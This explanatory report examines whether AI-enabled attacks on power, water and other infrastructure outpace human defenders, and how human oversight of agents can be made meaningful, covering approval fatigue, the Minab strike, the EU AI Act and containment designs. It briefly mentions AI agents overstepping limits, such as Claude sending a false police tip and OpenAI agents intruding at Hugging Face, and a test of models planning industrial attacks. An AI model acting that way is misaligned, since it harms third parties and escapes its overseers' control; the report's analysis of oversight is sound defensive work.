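Copying a customer database does harm as soon as the copy is complete, but taking control of a town's water pumps may do none for hours, until the pipes run dry. For power, water and transport, the argument that attacks could happen too fast for human defenders to stop is therefore strongest for processes that become dangerous within minutes, and weaker for much faster or much slower ones.

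### From the office to the pump

A water company usually has an office network, which carries email and bills, and a control network, which runs the plant. On the control network, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers read sensors and then start pumps or open valves. Operators watch the process on screens in a control room.

Companies used to keep their office networks separate from the networks that control plant equipment. They connected them so that managers could see production figures and contractors could fix equipment remotely. A good connection lets data out of the plant without letting commands in. Many connections let commands in too, and some controllers can be reached directly from the internet.

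Logins matter in physical systems for the same reasons as in an office. Control-room staff may share one account because logging in during an emergency takes time. If an engineer uses the same password for email and for the plant, whoever steals it can try it on both. A contractor's login may give access to the controls of twenty small utilities. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, warns that owners who rely on contractors may not realise that their systems are exposed. Owners are unlikely to revoke a contractor's remote access if they don't know it exists.

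An intruder can also stop a physical service without touching its controls. In May 2021, criminals got into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the US East Coast's fuel, through an old remote-access account that required only a password. They locked business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution.

### Fractions of a second and hours

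For a physical process, the right side of the timing condition has two parts:

*time to harm = time to reach the controls + time for the process to become dangerous*

The second part varies enormously. The times below are rough and differ from site to site.

| Event | Time until danger or lost service | What normally acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | About a tenth of a second | Automatic protection |
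| Sudden loss of a large power station | Seconds | Automatic reserves |
| Train passing a red signal | Seconds to minutes | Automatic brakes, where fitted |
| Furnace overheating | Minutes to hours | An operator, then an automatic shutdown |
| Pumps stopping below a full water tower | Hours | An operator |

Engineers long ago automated the response to short circuits because nobody in a control room can react in a tenth of a second, so an AI agent gains nothing there by being faster than a person. The danger depends on whether an intruder can interfere with the protection equipment itself. Defenders would have to notice the intrusion beforehand, and they may have days or weeks to do so.

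When the physical process is slow, people have time to respond. Suppose a water tower holds 600 cubic metres and the town uses 100 an hour, so the water lasts six hours after the pumps stop. If an agent needed 35 minutes to reach the controls, the operators would have 6 hours and 35 minutes in total. If a human intruder needed five hours, they would have 11. The agent reaches the controls more than eight times as fast, but its whole attack still takes more than half as long as the human's, because the tower empties at the same rate in both cases. A control room with staff on duty could respond in time to either attack, but the Dutch volunteers who needed 28 hours would have been too late for both.

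Human response time is the limit for processes that fail at intermediate speed, such as a furnace or a boiler, which may leave an operator ten minutes to act. The operator also has to know that something is wrong. On 14 August 2003, with no attacker involved, a software fault left an Ohio power company without working alarms for almost two hours while its lines began to fail. The final cascade then took about seven minutes and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The operators could have prevented the blackout before the cascade began, but they could do very little once it had started.

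Stopping usually makes a train safe, and designers build railway signals to turn red when they fail. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so its crew need working controls until it lands.

### What the authorities warned of in 2026

The best-known forecast comes from the NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

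Ransomware that locks a power company's billing system would fulfil this forecast, even if the power stayed on and a person directed the attack throughout. But the agency clearly has physical effects in mind too. *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (ABC News, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, listed electricity switching, dams and refrigeration among the processes that now depend on software. In its review, the agency also names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and considers it highly likely that China intends to do so, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026).

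The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can decide what counts as normal. This advantage is probably greater at a pumping station than in an office, because pumps do much the same thing every day and an unusual command stands out. Operators benefit from it only if they monitor the control network.

On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns, under way since at least October, against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement" (quoted in Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The United States counts government offices as critical infrastructure, so the phrase doesn't necessarily mean power stations or waterworks. The FBI named no victims. The tools it described automate an attack from the first scan to the theft of data (Constantin, 2026,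 *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*), which is not physical damage.

The FBI also wants basic containment, such as isolating a system, to run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. This is good advice for an office laptop, but whether it suits an industrial controller depends on the process being controlled, because cutting the connection may leave operators unable to monitor a furnace that is still burning.

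### Attempts, intrusions and damage

Reports of attacks on infrastructure often fail to distinguish between attempted intrusions, successful intrusions and physical effects. The attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 included all three.

CISA counted more than 100 water systems as targets in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. That is roughly one in 500 of the country's community water systems, which number about 50,000. Utilities in at least a dozen states reported possible intrusions, but ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption of supply or treatment in early August. Physical effects were rarer. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers affected the water pressure in some towns and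 that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

Other cases that year had clearer effects. Sabin cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the wider supply. In October, an attack on refrigeration systems spoiled fresh food in French supermarkets (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the finance minister put the number of affected shops at about 700 of the country's 10,000. The attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russia's security service, could have cut off 500,000 people but failed.

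No public case up to early December 2026 shows an AI agent causing physical harm through a cyberattack. The nearest evidence is an August warning from the five US agencies that unidentified attackers were using scripts written by AI models against industrial controllers. Sabin reports that the targeted device had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. A person who runs a model-written script is carrying out an assisted attack, not an autonomous one. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

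The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring, because months after an incident outsiders may still not know what kind of plant the attackers entered, as in the British incident, let alone whether an AI agent chose the steps of the attack.

### What still limits attackers

An intruder can take over a controller without knowing what it controls. Valve 14 might feed a boiler or a staff shower, and two plants with identical controllers may use them differently. Attackers therefore used to need engineers, manuals and often a copy of the equipment to practise on.

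AI is weakening this limit. The five agencies think AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack software for industrial systems. In The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, Brian Proctor, chief executive of the security company Frenos, says the barrier "that used to be expertise is now time".

Frenos also tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, across 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). The strongest foreign model with freely available weights succeeded in 36.2% of its attempts, and the strongest American one in 5.2%. Frenos didn't name the models, and it sells protection against such attacks. The test's simple set-up may have understated what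 the models can do.

But the researchers gave the models information about the targets that a real attacker would have to find, and the models only had to produce plans. An agent can find out at once whether a stolen password works by trying it, but it may not learn whether its plan for a chemical plant is right until it acts, and a wrong action may alert the operators. An attacker who can afford a realistic replica of the plant avoids much of this problem.

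Ignorance doesn't make an intruder harmless, either. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attempt may disrupt a plant.

Independent safety systems are a second limit. Many dangerous plants have separate sensors and controllers whose only job is to shut the process down when it leaves safe bounds. Some protection is purely mechanical, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, and an intruder can't control it through any login. Digital safety systems are less secure if they share a network with the plant's other systems. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. The US advisory of August 2026 lists safety controllers among the equipment attackers are now targeting.

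A safety shutdown protects the plant and its workers better than it protects customers. If the plant is a power station, its customers may still lose electricity.

The third limit is that people can often run equipment by hand. When intruders cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and restored it within hours. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some American water utilities took their systems offline and switched to manual mode in July 2026. Manual operation requires enough people nearby who know how to do it. A utility with three field workers can run one pumping station by hand more easily than it can run thirty, and many operators are already short of staff. New equipment may have no manual controls. Manual operation would be hardest during an attack on many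 sites at once, which agents make easier to carry out.

### Scharre's flash war

With autonomous weapons, the fear is that two sides' machines could trigger each other's attacks. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, makes this argument in his book *Army of None* (2018). He calls the result a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped make share prices collapse within minutes.

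Suppose two hostile navies patrol the same strait with unmanned boats. One boat mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires. The other side's boats fire back under rules their commanders approved months earlier. Neither government ordered the battle, and both learn of it only after it has started.

For this to happen, states must first let weapons fire without waiting for a person's approval. They have a reason to, since the side that waits may lose its boats. Ships already have defences that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. But governments can allow automatic fire for defence without allowing it for attack. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the agreement covers nothing else.

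The argument also assumes that nobody can predict how the two sides' systems will interact, which is its most convincing premise. Rivals keep their software secret, so neither can test against the other's real system, and OpenAI did not predict how 1,200 of its own agents would behave together.

The premise that attacks outpace human response is weaker for physical systems. A boat needs hours to cross a strait, even if a machine can make decisions in a millisecond. After the first exchange of fire, there may be no other weapons in range, which would give leaders much more time to find out what happened than they would have with missiles.

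Finally, leaders must be unable or unwilling to stop. No one has the authority to halt two hostile states the way a stock exchange can pause trading for everyone. Leaders can still decide to treat an incident as an accident, and may find this easier when no one has died. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But he had hours to reconsider, which leaders would not have in a flash war.

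No flash war has ever happened, so the case for expecting one rests mostly on analogy. The case is probably strongest for cyberattacks, because no forces have to move and the attacker is often hard to identify. OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents as the intruders at Hugging Face. A state whose software retaliated within seconds would have to guess who had attacked it.

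## When a human decision counts as control

Governments and companies usually respond to such worries by promising to keep a human in the loop. But a person can have a role in the process without being able to change what happens.

### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose Nadia's company buys a defensive agent that can disable accounts, and the agent suspects that an intruder is using hers.

- With a human in the loop, the agent asks an analyst, and the account stays open until the analyst approves.
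- With a human on the loop, the agent disables the account by itself while an analyst supervises and can intervene.
- With humans out of the loop, the agent disables the account and nobody is watching.

An analyst in the loop who approves every request without reading it only adds delay. An analyst on the loop whose screen refreshes every ten minutes is out of the loop for anything that happens between refreshes. A colleague who wrote the rule the agent is applying may have more influence than either analyst, even when he is off duty.

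### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to describe what these labels leave out. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had been demanding "meaningful human control", and many states agreed, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, you control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is your own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help, know that he should go, and still be unable to leave the house. His behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions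 for control.

The first is **tracking**, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The system must also be one that would have acted differently if those facts had been different, so a record of correct decisions is not enough. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A defensive agent that recognises intruders by the hour of their login has the same defect, because it would treat Nadia as an intruder when she works late.

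The second condition is **tracing**, which means that at least one person who designs or uses the system must both understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If the programmers know the system's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the system, nobody meets the condition.

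Neither condition requires a person to be present at the moment of action. A system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, just as a drunk driver's responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Control does not make an action good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame because they control the weapon.

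The account is easier to accept than to apply. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on system design, calls the two conditions high-level requirements and notes that the more specific properties engineers need are still missing. For a defender who has to rule on an agent's request, four practical conditions follow fairly directly:

1. She has enough time to consider the request.
2. She has enough information to tell a good request from a bad one.
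3. She has the authority to refuse.
4. Her refusal changes the outcome.

She needs the first two for her decision to respond to the facts, and the last two for the system to respond to her. Tracing also requires that somebody checked all this beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators have a duty to find out whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make it possible to find out.

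### 1,500 approvals an hour

If the defensive agent takes 1,500 actions an hour, about the rate CrowdStrike estimated for attackers' agents, and an analyst has to approve each one, she has 2.4 seconds to read the request, look at what the account has been doing and decide. If a proper review takes 30 seconds, one hour of requests would take her twelve and a half hours. The company would need thirteen analysts working without breaks, or the agent would spend most of its time waiting for approval.

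Now suppose she spends Monday morning setting limits. The agent may isolate any office laptop and disable any ordinary account for up to an hour. It may never touch the payments server, and it must ask about everything else. If 1,497 of the 1,500 actions fall within the limits, she gets three questions an hour and can spend up to 20 minutes on each.

She has gained control under the four conditions, even though, by the labels, she is no longer in the loop for 99.8% of the agent's actions. She can now refuse three requests for good reasons, whereas before she could only have refused at random. This holds only if the limits route the right three requests to her.

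### Why people approve things they should refuse

Giving people more time doesn't guarantee that they will use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained one reason in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator gets less practice as the machine improves, and even a motivated person can't watch a screen for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge thought that checking the machine's decisions in real time was "an impossible task" if the machine weighed more information than the operator could, and did so faster.

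People also tend to trust an automated aid over other evidence in front of them, which is called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event that the instruments showed, students who had the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, every professional pilot who received a false engine fire message shut the engine down, even though other instruments showed nothing wrong.

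A related problem is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The best measurements come from the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of the requests to run a command or take a similar step. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

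In an Anthropic experiment, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

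The people caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

This result is open to doubt because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and because Anthropic published the study to support a change that makes its product more convenient to use. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably have been harder to catch. The company's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

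The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting. Some of these rejections must have been about taste rather than safety. Still, people seem to judge one plan much more carefully than the hundred commands that carry it out. This supports the analyst's decision to spend her Monday morning on limits.

Security analysts often do better with AI advice. In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2025 benchmark by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 148 security professionals investigated simulated alerts. Those with an AI assistant finished 45 to 61% faster and were 22 to 29% more accurate. The assistant's maker, Dropzone AI, was a partner in the study. Even taken at face value, such averages are weak evidence of oversight. If analysts alone are right 70% of the time and the assistant 90%, analysts who copy its every answer will improve by 20 percentage points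 without catching any of its mistakes.

### The approver who always agrees and the stop button out of reach

Suppose an analyst approved all 400 of the agent's requests last month. The agent may have been right every time, or the analyst may never have read the requests. Her record doesn't show which is true, because tracking depends on what she would have done with a bad request. Her employer could test this by including one, as the experiment did. If she catches it, she was in control all along, even though she had never refused a request.

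An emergency stop can fail in the opposite way, when the person is alert and authorized to use it but acts too late. If the agent starts disabling the wrong accounts at 1,500 an hour and the analyst notices after 12 minutes, 300 people are already locked out, even if the stop then works instantly. The stop is still useful because it protects everyone else, and the 300 can get their accounts back. It would be much less useful if the agent had been deleting files with no backup.

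People may also not know what to stop. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Staff saw that something was wrong, but while looking for the cause they removed working code from other servers and made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million, most of it in 45 minutes. Its employees had the authority to stop the software and an obvious reason to do so, but they lacked the information to identify the fault.

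### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170.

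American forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends what to strike. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The Pentagon had still not released its findings on the school by 26 November, so public information about the causes comes mostly from unnamed people, who disagree.

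Some reports blame excessive trust in the software. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted such recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that investigators cited old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting.

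Others blame people for the school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) quotes former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the site probably came from a target list that analysts had built up over decades, and that the analysts had missed public information about the school that an internet search would have turned up. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, by the legal scholar Crootof (2026), compares the strike with two deadly American errors in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems didn't share information.

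Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A source close to Anthropic, whose Claude model ran inside Maven, said that Claude did not draw up target lists, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. But The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision to strike, and Bloomberg's sources also describe Maven as informing decisions that people made. If they are right, there was a human in the loop.

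It is unclear whether that person had enough time. A single reviewer checking a thousand targets in a day would have had 86 seconds for each, but fifty reviewers sharing the work would have had 72 minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' review time is "exceedingly small". Albergotti's sources say humans check targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the sources are right, a longer review of the same outdated records might well have ended in the same approval.

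The failure of information is much clearer. To explain tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used the example of a military system that must report children at a target if, and only if, they are there. According to nearly every published account of Minab, the records described a military site whether or not a school was there. A strike approved on that basis fails the tracking condition, whether Maven, an analyst or an unconnected database was most to blame.

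Tracing is harder to judge from outside. If staff overrated Maven's recommendations, they lacked the understanding that tracing requires. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the US administration had not directly accepted blame by July, but a government can avoid admitting responsibility even when its officers understood what they were doing.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known attempt to make human oversight a legal duty. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its decisions, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar means of halting it safely. Article 26 adds that whoever uses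 the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties cover information, authority and effect fairly well. The word "effectively" only implies a time requirement, so the law sets no minimum number of seconds that a company could be found to violate.

The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to apply only from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as running electricity or water supplies, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet.

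Even then, the Act will leave out many relevant systems. It exempts military systems, so it would not cover a European counterpart of Maven. In critical infrastructure, it covers AI used as a safety component, but its preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A water company's agent for disabling suspicious accounts would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, even though an error could lock operators out of the pumps.

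### Cases nobody foresaw

An analyst who sets limits in advance can't know what will happen later, so some critics of autonomous weapons deny that prior limits amount to control. One of them, Peter Asaro, holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, because good planning limits a weapon's use to circumstances where it will do what they intend.

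Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a human decision can count as control without being close in time to the action, but think he expects too much of existing procedures. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether civilians may be present, whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately. Few generals could assess all of this reliably. An analyst setting limits for a defensive agent faces similar questions with fewer staff.

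However, a person who approves every step can still miss the steps' combined effect. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction between reasons close to an action, such as wanting to send this email now, and the more distant aims behind it. A system can satisfy the close reasons and still fail the distant aims. An analyst might approve 200 account closures, each of them sensible, and find at the end of the day that nobody can run the payroll. A limit on the total number of closures would have caught this.

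The damage from an unforeseen case also depends on what the agent does by default. Claude was able to send its false tip to the Philadelphia police because a list of prohibited actions didn't cover it. With a list of permitted actions instead, anything unforeseen would have had to wait for a person's approval. But that person would have more requests to review. If 2% of the defensive agent's 1,500 actions an hour fall outside its list, the analyst gets 30 requests an hour, with two minutes for each, and by the afternoon she may be approving them without reading them.

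A list of permitted actions doesn't help when a familiar action is taken in unfamiliar circumstances. For example, an agent is allowed to isolate any office laptop, but one of them is temporarily controlling a laboratory freezer. An analyst with time to call the laboratory would make a better decision than simply following the rule, but with only 2.4 seconds to decide, she would isolate the laptop too.

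## Designs that keep human decisions where they matter

The analyst who set limits for a defensive agent on a Monday morning was applying a principle that security teams can use more widely. Machines should take steps that are fast, narrow and easy to undo, under rules people set beforehand, while people should make decisions that are broad, hard to undo or safe to delay.

### Which steps to automate

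Suppose software raises an alarm and can either act at once or ask a person first. Acting at once is better if

*p × H > (1 − p) × C*

Here *p* is the probability that the alarm is right, *H* is the harm an intruder would do while the software waited for an answer, and *C* is the harm a wrong action would do until somebody reversed it.

If one alarm in five is right, the software should act without waiting for an analyst only when the harm an intruder would do during the wait is more than four times the harm of acting by mistake. An employee whose session is ended by mistake spends a minute logging in again, so the software should end the session immediately. Shutting down the company's login system by mistake might stop 2,000 people from working for three hours. Few intruders do four times that much damage in the 20 minutes an analyst needs, so the software should leave that decision to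 the analyst. It can also wait when an attack is slow, because the intruder does little harm in that time.

The table sorts six responses from the easiest to automate to the hardest.

| Response | Cost of a mistake | How to undo it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one session | One person logs in again | Log in | Software |
| Isolate one office laptop | One person stops working | Reconnect it | Software |
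| Disable an ordinary account for an hour | One person loses email and files | Re-enable it | Software, with an analyst reviewing it within the hour |
| Pause an AI agent | Work that depends on the agent stops | Restart it and check unfinished tasks | Software for most agents, the owner for critical ones |
| Wipe a server | Data and evidence may be lost | Restore a backup, if there is one | A person |
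| Shut down the login system | Nobody can work | Restart it, with access that doesn't depend on it | Two senior people |

The order can change with the circumstances. Disabling a nurse's account during a night shift may do more harm than pausing most agents. This is why the NCSC's framework doesn't rely on reversibility alone.

### Authorising containment in advance

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, makes a strong case for automatic containment in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). Some alerts, such as those for theft of stored passwords, are rarely false, yet many organisations still have an analyst check them and then other departments discuss them. Hutchins would automatically isolate the machine and lock the credentials as soon as such an alert appears. He argues that a company can later reconnect a machine or unlock an account, but can't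 undo a ransomware attack.

This design lets people make the decision weeks before an attack, when they have time to consult whoever runs the affected systems. It doesn't require AI, since nearly all security software for laptops and servers already supports it.

It also removes a delay that faster analysis would leave in place. Security teams often don't control the accounts and machines they need to shut off, so acting on an alert can take days. MalwareTech points out that if the remedy takes 30 minutes, an intruder with the average breakout time of 29 minutes still breaks out first, even if an AI analyst reads the alert in a millisecond.

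Hutchins's claim in September 2026 that AI attacks were extremely rare looks out of date after the campaigns that CrowdStrike and the NCSC described that autumn. He also relied on a test in which an AI model mostly failed, but newer models have done much better. His argument for containment doesn't depend on either point, because it applies to any fast intruder.

Automatic containment can fail by being too narrow. A team may clean one machine after another while the intruder keeps using a stolen login that nobody has revoked, so containment rules should cover both machines and credentials. Rules also go out of date, because a laptop that was safe to isolate in March may be running laboratory equipment by October.

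### Making access end sooner

Disabling Nadia's account may not stop an intruder straight away, because a stolen token can keep working afterwards. One remedy is to issue credentials that expire quickly. If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its life, a 60-minute token has 30 minutes left on average, while a 5-minute token has two and a half minutes.

Expiry works even if nobody has noticed the theft or decided to respond. But it can't prevent harm that takes only a few minutes, and CrowdStrike saw data begin to leave one network within four minutes.

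Short-lived credentials also make the login service more important, because programs have to renew their credentials more often. If the service fails for half an hour, about half the people with 60-minute tokens can keep working throughout, but everyone with a 5-minute token is locked out within five minutes.

The other remedy is to tell every service as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, approved final versions of its Shared Signals standards in September 2025. Under these standards, when an analyst disables Nadia's account, the login service can send a signed message to every service that has subscribed. Messages can concern the whole account or a single session, for example that the session has ended or that her laptop no longer meets the company's security rules. In the earlier example of a token stolen at minute 0, a file store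 that received the message a minute after the analyst acted could refuse the token at minute 13 instead of minute 60.

This removes most of the action time, but only at services that subscribe and respond. The standards let each recipient decide how to respond, so a company needs to test what its suppliers do with a message and how long they take. A mistaken message could also log Nadia out of 40 services at once. She can log in again, but if one supplier's software reacts to a disabled account by deleting its files, the mistake can't be undone.

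### Slowing down powerful changes

A company can also give itself more time by delaying the changes that would help an intruder most, such as appointing a new administrator or replacing an existing administrator's recovery phone number. Suppose new administrator rights take effect after four hours, and all current administrators get a message immediately. A team that responds in 35 minutes can cancel a suspicious change well before it takes effect, but the Dutch volunteers, who needed 28 hours, could not.

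Apple has offered iPhone owners a similar delay since January 2024. When the feature is on and the phone is away from familiar places, anyone changing the Apple account password must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass the check again. The delay gives the owner of a stolen phone time to report it lost.

Delays should normally apply to granting rights and not to removing them, because a wrongful removal is easier to repair than a wrongful grant. The main drawback is that delays can hold up defenders who need new rights quickly in an emergency. Defenders could skip the delay if two people approved the urgent change, so that the decision isn't left to one person.

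If two approvers each miss one bad request in ten and judge independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. In practice, the second approver can often see that the first has already agreed. If the second always follows the first, they still miss one in ten, and the second approval only adds delay. Both need enough time, information and authority to make their approval effective, and at least one of them must be available when a request arrives.

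### Circuit breakers and the crash of 2010

A circuit breaker pauses an agent or account when its activity passes a set limit. In the earlier example, a faulty defensive agent locked out 300 people in the 12 minutes before an analyst noticed. It was disabling 25 accounts a minute, so a breaker set at 50 accounts would have paused it after two minutes. The breaker should run outside the agent, where the agent can't change it. Pausing an agent is usually better than deleting it because investigators can examine what it was doing, and its owner can restart it if the alarm was false.

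The best evidence that a very short automatic halt can help comes from the American stock market. On 6 May 2010, share prices fell steeply within minutes and then mostly recovered. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, jointly found that a large automated sale of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index had run short of buyers. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in these futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

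Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what had happened. The pause probably helped by giving buyers' orders time to arrive, but this was a single event, and the price might have turned without the pause. It covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling for several minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the worst of the crash.

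Computer networks differ from markets in two ways that weaken the analogy. A market can correct itself during a short pause because a falling price attracts buyers, but only the defenders oppose an intruder, and they can do little in five seconds. A paused account must therefore stay paused until a person or a reliable automatic check has examined it, which is much more disruptive than a five-second halt. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the theft of medical records.

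Breakers can also cause trouble when many trip together. After 2010, regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares and funds. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 of these pauses occurred, mostly in funds that hold shares, and traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth. Something similar could happen at a company whose agents depend on one another. If a breaker paused the purchasing agent, the payments agent might stop receiving invoices and behave oddly enough to trip its own breaker.

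### Named owners and offline keys

A register of agents gives each agent its own identity and a named owner, and lists what it is allowed to access. An analyst working at night can use it to see what else will stop if she pauses an agent, which helps her decide faster, though the pause itself takes just as long.

SANS, which sells security training, suggests an easy test. An organisation picks a service account at random and times how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach.

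Registers go out of date when owners leave, or when one person becomes responsible for, say, 400 agents and can't say what they all do. A company could ask owners to confirm every 90 days that each agent is still needed, and pause any agent whose owner doesn't reply. A forgotten agent may be running the payroll, so it's safer to pause it on a weekday morning, when someone can restart it.

Shutting down a login system is reversible only if someone can still get in to restart it. Recovery access kept offline gives staff a way in when the normal ones fail. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. It also disabled the internal tools engineers would have used to fix the problem, so the company had to send people to the data centres.

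To avoid this, a company can keep a few emergency administrator credentials, such as hardware keys in a safe, that work without the normal login service. Microsoft advises customers of its identity service to have at least two emergency accounts. These accounts mainly speed up recovery, but they may also speed up containment, because a director is more likely to approve a drastic shutdown if she knows how to end it.

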